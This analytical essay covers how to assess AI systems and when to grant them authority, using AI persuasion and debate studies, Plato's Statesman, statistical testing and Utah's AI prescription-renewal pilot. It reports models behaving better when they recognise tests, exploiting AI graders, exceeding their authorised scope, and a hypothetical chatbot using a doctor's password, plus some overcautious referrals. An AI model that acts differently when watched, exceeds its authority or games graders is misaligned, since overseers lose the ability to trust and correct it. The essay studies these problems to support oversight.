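Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured whether ordinary people notice false claims. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

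In another of their experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6p, and an AI system increased it by 21.3p.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as debaters with extra coaching. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which would leave about 23 seconds to check each of 37 claims.

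Accuracy mattered little, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05).

Policy opinions often have no right answer, so these results don't show how easily AI can persuade an assessor to accept a wrong diagnosis. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring when an assessor has to approve an answer on the spot.

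### Debate

A persuasive system might do less harm if an equally persuasive one argued against it. In a debate, as AI researchers use the word:

1. Two equally capable systems each defend a different answer to the same question.
2. Each writes an argument without seeing what the other is writing in that round.
3. They read each other's arguments and reply for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, chooses an answer.

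Developers who use debate for training reward the winner, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than defending one and that honesty therefore becomes the best way to win. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong.

In early experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But in later experiments where judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judges answer alone. Some of the early benefit probably came from debaters showing the judge evidence rather than helping the judge reason.

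*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged disputed factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate. All five kinds of judge in the study, four of them AI, did better with debate than with consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Each human judge chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic, so their first score was unlikely to be far above the 50% expected from guessing.

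| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Chance could explain the changes for Gemini and Claude. With a single adviser, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Debate helped people, but they still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time. Their confidence was informative, since those who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

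*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique may give most of the benefit with less computation.

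The same conditions make sense for a patient. She can check a critic's claim that her notes list a blood thinner, but she has to take its word that the drug has left her blood by now. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the related point that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

There is early evidence that debate is useful in training too. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first study to show that debate training makes models exploit an AI grader's weaknesses less than ordinary training on AI ratings does. They also cite work in which models trained through debate still learned to exploit the judge.

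### Ten judges who make the same mistakes

Developers often use several models as assessors and take a majority vote. As with Goldman's guru and his followers, agreement adds little if the judges would make the same mistakes. If k judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Adding more judges of this kind hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here.

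The judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) were more independent, with a correlation of 0.21, so ten of them were worth about 3.5 fully independent judges. Ignoring shared errors made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where the evidence didn't justify it.

Choosing the best models doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. A chatbot's assessor may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot, and so approve them.

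Using different models as judges can help, although the evidence is limited. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of five different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it didn't help panels of copies of one model. People did best by voting. Groups of human judges were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it, and discussing it afterwards gave individual judges no clear further gain.

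### Blind grading and checkable claims

Blind grading hides who produced an answer, so a famous name can't influence the mark, but the answer itself can still mislead the assessor. In Wen and colleagues' study, people graded blind and still accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training.

An assessor's judgement can be unstable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. An assessor who doesn't notice such a swap may not have had a strong reason for her choice.

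Breaking an answer into claims gives her something more definite to judge. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, two of them false. Checking five at random gives her a 45% chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking ten gives her a 76% chance. She should choose which claims to check after the system has answered, because a system may learn to satisfy predictable checks, as the programs that passed the assessors' tests suggest. Even checking every claim may not be enough, because some of the story model's arguments went wrong in the step from one claim to the next.

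### Where an expert is still needed

A novice can use several of these remedies without help. She can check a quotation against her notes, ask a system that hasn't defended the answer to look for mistakes in it, and get friends to vote before they discuss it. All of these work better if she takes her time. But she usually can't tell whether a critic knows more than she does, or whether three chatbots agree because they are right. Blind grading does little for her either, since she still has to judge a medical opinion after the author's name is removed.

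Someone has to supply correct answers to measure how good the assessors are. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, so experts needn't read everything. A hospital could ask doctors to settle 200 headache cases, then use those cases to measure how often its assessors, human or AI, accept a wrong answer and whether they make the same mistakes. It would need new cases each time the AI giving the answers was trained further. When assessors judged programs in Wen and colleagues' study, they accepted 30% of wrong answers before the AI was trained and 48% afterward, so an error rate measured before training would have been badly out of date.

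## What should be shown before a system is given discretion?

A hospital that knows how often its assessors accept wrong answers can estimate how good a chatbot's advice about headaches is. The hospital still has to decide whether the chatbot may order scans, or send patients home, without a doctor's signature. Plato discusses a similar decision in the *Statesman*. The Visitor, who has been using the method of division to separate the true ruler from his rivals, asks whether someone who really knows how to govern should have to obey written laws.

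### Why rules fit an expert badly

The Visitor thinks a true expert shouldn't have to obey them, for these reasons:

1. People and their circumstances differ, and human affairs never stay the same.
2. A law gives one simple instruction to everybody for all time.
3. So no law can prescribe exactly what is best in every case.
4. Someone with expert knowledge can see what is best in the case in front of him.
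5. So if the expert has to follow the law even where it conflicts with his knowledge, the result will be worse.

He compares the law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody depart from his orders or question them, even when something better turns up. Legislators write general rules because they can't sit beside every citizen for a lifetime, just as a trainer prescribes the same exercises to a whole group.

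His best example is a doctor who leaves written instructions for his patients before a journey. The doctor comes home earlier than expected and finds that a change in the winds, or something else he hadn't foreseen, has made a different treatment better. It would be absurd for him to insist on the old instructions because he had written them down, since they were only a substitute for his judgement while he was away.

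The Visitor also says that a doctor whose expertise benefits his patients is still a doctor if he treats them against their will. Modern medicine rightly rejects this, since knowing what would do a patient good doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. But the Visitor's point about rules doesn't depend on his point about consent. A hospital protocol for headaches will miss some patients whom a good doctor would scan, even if every patient agrees to whatever she suggests.

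### What if nobody can find the expert?

The Visitor then imagines citizens who have come to distrust doctors. Doctors cut and burn people, charge them for it, and sometimes take money from a patient's relatives or enemies to kill him. So the assembly takes over medicine. Anyone may speak, whether or not he knows the subject, and whatever the majority approves becomes law. Each year the citizens choose officials by lot to treat the sick according to these laws, and afterwards put those officials on trial for any departure from them. They also prosecute anyone who investigates health beyond what the laws contain. Young Socrates says that the crafts would disappear and that life, already hard, would become unbearable.

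Yet the Visitor thinks an official who knows no more medicine than anyone else, and who ignores the laws out of greed or to do a friend a favour, would be worse, because the laws at least came from some experience. He concludes that where there is no true expert, the second-best course is to let nobody break the laws.

Rowe (2024), in *Contemporary Politikoi [Statesmen] and Other Sophists in Plato's Political Dialogues*, describes written law in the dialogue as a fallback for when no knowledgeable person is available. The Visitor remarks that cities don't produce kings as hives produce king bees, immediately superior in body and mind, so people have to meet and write laws, "chasing after the traces of the truest constitution" (Rowe's translation). On Rowe's reading, the Visitor rejects all existing politicians as impostors, even those in law-abiding cities, because none of them has the knowledge.

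The case for discretion thus needs two further premises, that an expert exists and that other people can recognise him, and the argument about rules supports neither. A quack can accept all five steps and demand the same freedom as a doctor, so a hospital convinced by the argument still has to find out whether it is dealing with a doctor or a quack.

Scholars disagree about how much expertise the laws contain. The Visitor says they rest on long experience and on advisers who persuaded the majority. Many readers take this to mean that good laws come close to what an expert would prescribe. Rowe doubts it, because persuading a majority doesn't require knowledge. He thinks law-abiding cities certainly get one part of the law right, the part that keeps officials within their powers. If so, a rule can be worth having even when it contains no expertise, because it limits the damage an imitator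 can do.

Sharples (1994), in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, raises a broader objection, following the philosopher Karl Popper. The most confident claims to knowledge often turn out to be wrong, so political theorists might do better to put checks on anyone who claims such knowledge than to look for the person who has it. This seems right about politics, where people disagree about the goals. In medicine, checks are less of an alternative to finding someone with knowledge, because the checker must be able to tell a good decision from a bad one.

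A simple calculation shows how recognition and checks fit together. Let q be the probability that a candidate is a real expert, G the benefit of giving discretion to an expert, and L the harm of giving it to an imitator. Discretion is worth granting, on average, only if

qG > (1 − q)L, which means q > L / (G + L).

If the harm from trusting an imitator would be nine times the benefit from trusting an expert, the hospital should be at least 90% sure that the candidate is an expert. If somebody checks the decisions and catches most of the bad ones, so that the harm falls to a third of the benefit, 25% is enough. Plato considers only two arrangements, an expert bound by no rules and officials who may never depart from the rules. A hospital can also let a candidate make decisions under close supervision, and use the results to decide whether to supervise it less.

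### An able system may not be a trustworthy one

Plato's suspicious citizens complain that doctors take money to poison patients, not that doctors are ignorant. A doctor needs to know medicine to do this, and a better doctor would be harder to catch. Competence is the ability to do a job well. Trustworthiness also requires that the agent use this ability for its assigned purpose, stay within its authority, and behave the same way when nobody is watching.

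Ordinary tests measure the first much better than the second. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported evidence that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This recognition made the models less likely to take covert actions against their instructions.

Tests can understate how often a model exceeds its authority if the model recognises that it's being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but exceeds its authority in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise. The assessor will measure a rate of 1%. If the model can tell that its real work isn't a test, the rate there will be 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

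Competent systems can also overstep without hiding it. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in internal tests on staying within its authorised scope. The report is weak evidence of how often the model overstepped, but it suggests that OpenAI thought the fault serious enough to hold back a capable model.

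A hospital could test whether a chatbot stays within its authority by giving it a patient who needs an urgent scan, a booking system that refuses the request, and a doctor's password left in the notes. The chatbot should report the problem to a person. Using the password may get the patient scanned sooner, so a test that counted only medical results would reward the chatbot for exceeding its authority. The hospital should mix such cases into ordinary work, where they are harder to recognise as tests, and compare the chatbot's behaviour there with its behaviour in obvious tests.

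Restricting what an AI system can do is often easier than establishing that it is trustworthy. A hospital chatbot with no access to the prescribing system can't change a dose, however it behaves. But restrictions also make a system less useful, and they can have gaps that a capable system finds before the hospital does.

### How much testing is enough?

No number of successful trials proves that a system will never fail, but it can limit how often the system is likely to fail. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5%:

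(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, so a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year could make up to 1,000 serious mistakes. After 30,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.01%, or up to 10 mistakes a year. A hospital could run 300 trials in a few weeks, but doctors would need a very long time to mark 30,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so one mistake in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1.6%.

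The rule requires the trials to resemble the system's real work, and it is easy to count the wrong trials. Suppose a chatbot gives safe advice to 300 headache patients in a row, three of whom had a dangerous condition. Only those three cases test whether the chatbot misses emergencies. A chatbot that misses 63% of emergencies would still have a 5% chance of getting all three right.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 cases look like 300 trials, but if the chatbot always treats the ten versions alike, they count as only 30, and the limit is about 10%. Repeating the same cases after fixing each failure is worse, because the final clean run mainly shows that the developers have fixed those cases.

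The calculation also stops applying after an update, because the record covers only the version that produced it, and a new version may fail where the old one succeeded. The record doesn't cover new conditions either. A chatbot tested on adults who speak fluent English has no record with children or with patients who use an interpreter. The hospital may have good reasons to expect similar results with these patients, but it can't get those reasons from the rule of three.

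Requiring a perfect score can also reject good systems. A chatbot that misses one emergency in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of missing at least one in a trial of 300 emergencies. Allowing repeated attempts can let worse systems pass. A chatbot that misses 1% of emergencies has only a 5% chance of passing one trial, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten trials on fresh cases. The hospital therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance and compare the chatbot with its own doctors, who also miss emergencies.

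### How hospitals give doctors more authority

Hospitals face a version of this problem with every new doctor. A medical degree shows that she knows a good deal, but the hospital doesn't let her do everything on her first day. In 2005, the medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors should decide separately about each "entrustable professional activity", a piece of work such as admitting a patient or performing a lumbar puncture. For each activity, they choose one of five levels:

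1. The trainee watches.
2. She does the work with a supervisor in the room.
3. She does it with a supervisor close enough to come quickly.
4. She does it alone, and a supervisor may look at the results later.
5. She supervises others who do it.

A trainee may be at level 4 for admitting patients and at level 2 for lumbar punctures. Rating each task separately also suits AI systems, since their abilities are uneven too. Besides competence, supervisors consider trustworthiness, including whether a trainee is honest about her mistakes and calls for help in time.

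The comparison between a language model and a medical trainee has limits. An update can change a model's abilities overnight, which rarely happens to a trainee. Thousands of copies of a model can also make the same mistake on the same day, while a trainee treats one patient at a time. Supervisors know from long experience what else a trainee can usually do if she can do one thing. They don't know this nearly as well for a language model, so an assessor should be slower to infer one ability from another.

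### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried a staged approach with an AI system that renews prescriptions. Its maker, Doctronic, signed an agreement with the state in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, lists 192 covered drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

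The system checks the patient's identity, looks at a photograph of the old label or bottle, and searches a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent medical events. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

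The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases. The last column applies the rule of three, generously assuming that each patient is one independent trial.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Limit on the failure rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
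| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

Two press accounts of these terms differ from the agreement. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives the first threshold in prescriptions, but the agreement counts patients. The difference matters because many patients come back for a second or third prescription, and two renewals for the same person aren't independent trials. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company samples 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase.

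The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but because no pass mark was agreed in advance, officials have to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but not to start the second, in which prescriptions would go out before a doctor had seen them.

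### What the pilot has found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and considered the other 31% too cautious.

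For every 100 requests, about six or seven renewals would have gone to the pharmacy even though the reviewing doctor wanted to know more first, and about nine patients would have had to see a doctor unnecessarily. The first kind of disagreement is more worrying, and the state's AI office seems to agree, since it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This method favors the AI because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the rate of agreement but couldn't lower it. A fairer method would also have sent a second doctor a random sample of the renewals the first had approved.

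Both figures are lower than earlier evidence suggested. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 online urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. The results don't contradict each other, because recommending treatment for a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription, but the high score was a poor predictor of how often doctors would agree with the renewals.

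Agreement can also hide gaps in the information, because the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered. If a patient on apixaban didn't mention that she had hit her head two days earlier, her record would look fine to both the AI and the doctor. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots found that people often leave out such facts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the system should need access to the patient's health record from an ordinary clinic. Interviewing some of the patients independently would also show how much the AI misses.

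About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and classed the disagreements seen so far as carrying at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Much of the data comes from the company's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

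Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (October 2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal in the pilot. So the pilot has tested the AI's recommendations but hasn't yet shown what happens when the AI acts before a doctor approves.

### Pass marks and later phases

Utah set clearer conditions for a second company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The AI must also refer the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. If agreement means the same thing in both pilots, Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall below Legion's first threshold.

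These marks are an improvement, although 250 requests are too few to apply the first one reliably. More than 98% agreement allows at most four disagreements, so an AI that doctors disagree with 3% of the time would pass about once in eight tries. The second test is harder to pass by luck because it has four times as many requests and allows at most nine disagreements.

The final phase of such pilots needs more thought than it usually gets. Suppose Doctronic's AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them were dangerous. A random review of 5% of renewals would have only a 23% chance of including any of the five, and a 10% review would have a 41% chance. Reviewers would do better to check most renewals of the riskiest drugs as well as a small random sample. The company would also have to follow up with patients, since some harm shows up only later.

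A system's authority can also grow without a new decision to extend it. In a commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that once an institution has accepted an AI system, its maker may change it substantially with less scrutiny than the original system received. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list once it has shown that its system is safe. Each new drug should have its own evidence, much as a trainee who may admit patients still needs permission to perform a lumbar puncture.

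Utah has since given AI systems other kinds of authority. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three further pilots, one of which lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe certain acne medicines for the first time. Clinicians will review the systems' decisions closely at the start. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the director of the state's AI office said that acne carries comparatively little risk. That makes it a reasonable place to start, but success with acne would be little evidence that an AI can safely prescribe blood thinners.

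### Putting the argument in writing

Test results alone don't show that a use is safe, because somebody has to explain why they apply to it. A safety case does this in a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long asked operators for one. The operator divides the main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states the argument's assumptions.

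For example, someone might claim that Doctronic's AI can safely renew apixaban for stable adults without a doctor's prior approval. The case could include these parts:

| Claim | Evidence | A weak point to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't prescribe anything else | Attempts to get round the software's limits | Attackers may find a method the testers missed |
| It notices when a patient needs a doctor | Doctors' reviews and follow-up of patients | The patient may not have mentioned a fall |
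| Someone will catch most of its mistakes | Records of pharmacists' queries and random audits | A small sample will miss rare mistakes |
| The results still apply | A log of updates and changes in the patients treated | A minor update may have larger effects than expected |

The main advantage of a safety case is that critics can see which claim they reject. The medical board's letter and the state's reply were partly about different things. The board was worried about what the AI would do alone, and the state answered that the AI wasn't acting alone yet. A safety case for the second phase would have had to address the board's worry.

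Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee honest thinking. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A company that wants to sell its AI has a stronger motive to make the same mistake, so whoever approves the case should work for someone else and get credit for finding faults in it.

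OpenAI accepted part of this approach in September 2026. After pausing training of its latest models, it said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press. Like a safety case, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But outsiders can't judge whether a developer's confidence is justified unless the developer sets out its argument and evidence.

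### An illustration: which headache patients need a scan?

The table below uses the example of a hypothetical hospital that wants a chatbot to decide which headache patients need a same-day scan. The numbers are not a recommended standard. The chatbot has to pass the tests in order, and each pass adds to its authority.

| Criterion | Test | Pass mark | Authority it would license | What should withdraw it |
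|---|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises danger | 300 unpublished cases, each a different patient with a confirmed dangerous condition | None missed | Drafting advice for a doctor who examines the patient herself | Any new version of the model, until it passes on fresh cases |
| It finds missing facts | 300 conversations with actors who reveal an important fact only if asked | At least as many facts found as by the hospital's doctors | Interviewing patients before the doctor sees them | Monthly checks in which doctors find more |
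| Its advice depends on the right facts | 300 pairs of cases that differ in one detail, which matters in half of them | The right response to the change in at least 295 pairs | Giving the doctor a recommendation she may sign without repeating the interview | Advice that follows a patient's wording or a senior colleague's opinion |
| It stays within its authority | 3,000 realistic tasks, mixed into ordinary work, in which overstepping would help | No violations | Ordering scans by itself | One deliberate violation |
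| It is safe in real use | 3,000 consecutive patients it would send home, each checked by a doctor first and followed up for a month | No dangerous condition missed | Sending low-risk patients home without prior approval | One missed bleed, or a marked change in the patients it sees |

The hospital lets the chatbot order scans before letting it send anyone home, because an unnecessary scan costs money and exposes the patient to some radiation, while a missed bleed may kill her. If the chatbot is well calibrated, its stated probabilities can help the hospital decide which patients count as low-risk. A long METR time horizon wouldn't replace any of the rows, since it measures the length of the coding tasks a model can finish.

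By the rule of three, the last test puts an upper bound on the rate of dangerous mistakes of about one in 1,000 patients sent home. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often the hospital's doctors make such mistakes and on what happens to patients who wait hours for a signature.

The last column works only if somebody has the authority and the means to act on it. If the hospital has cut its night-shift doctors because the chatbot sends most patients home, it can't go back to reviewing every decision on the night the chatbot misses a bleed.
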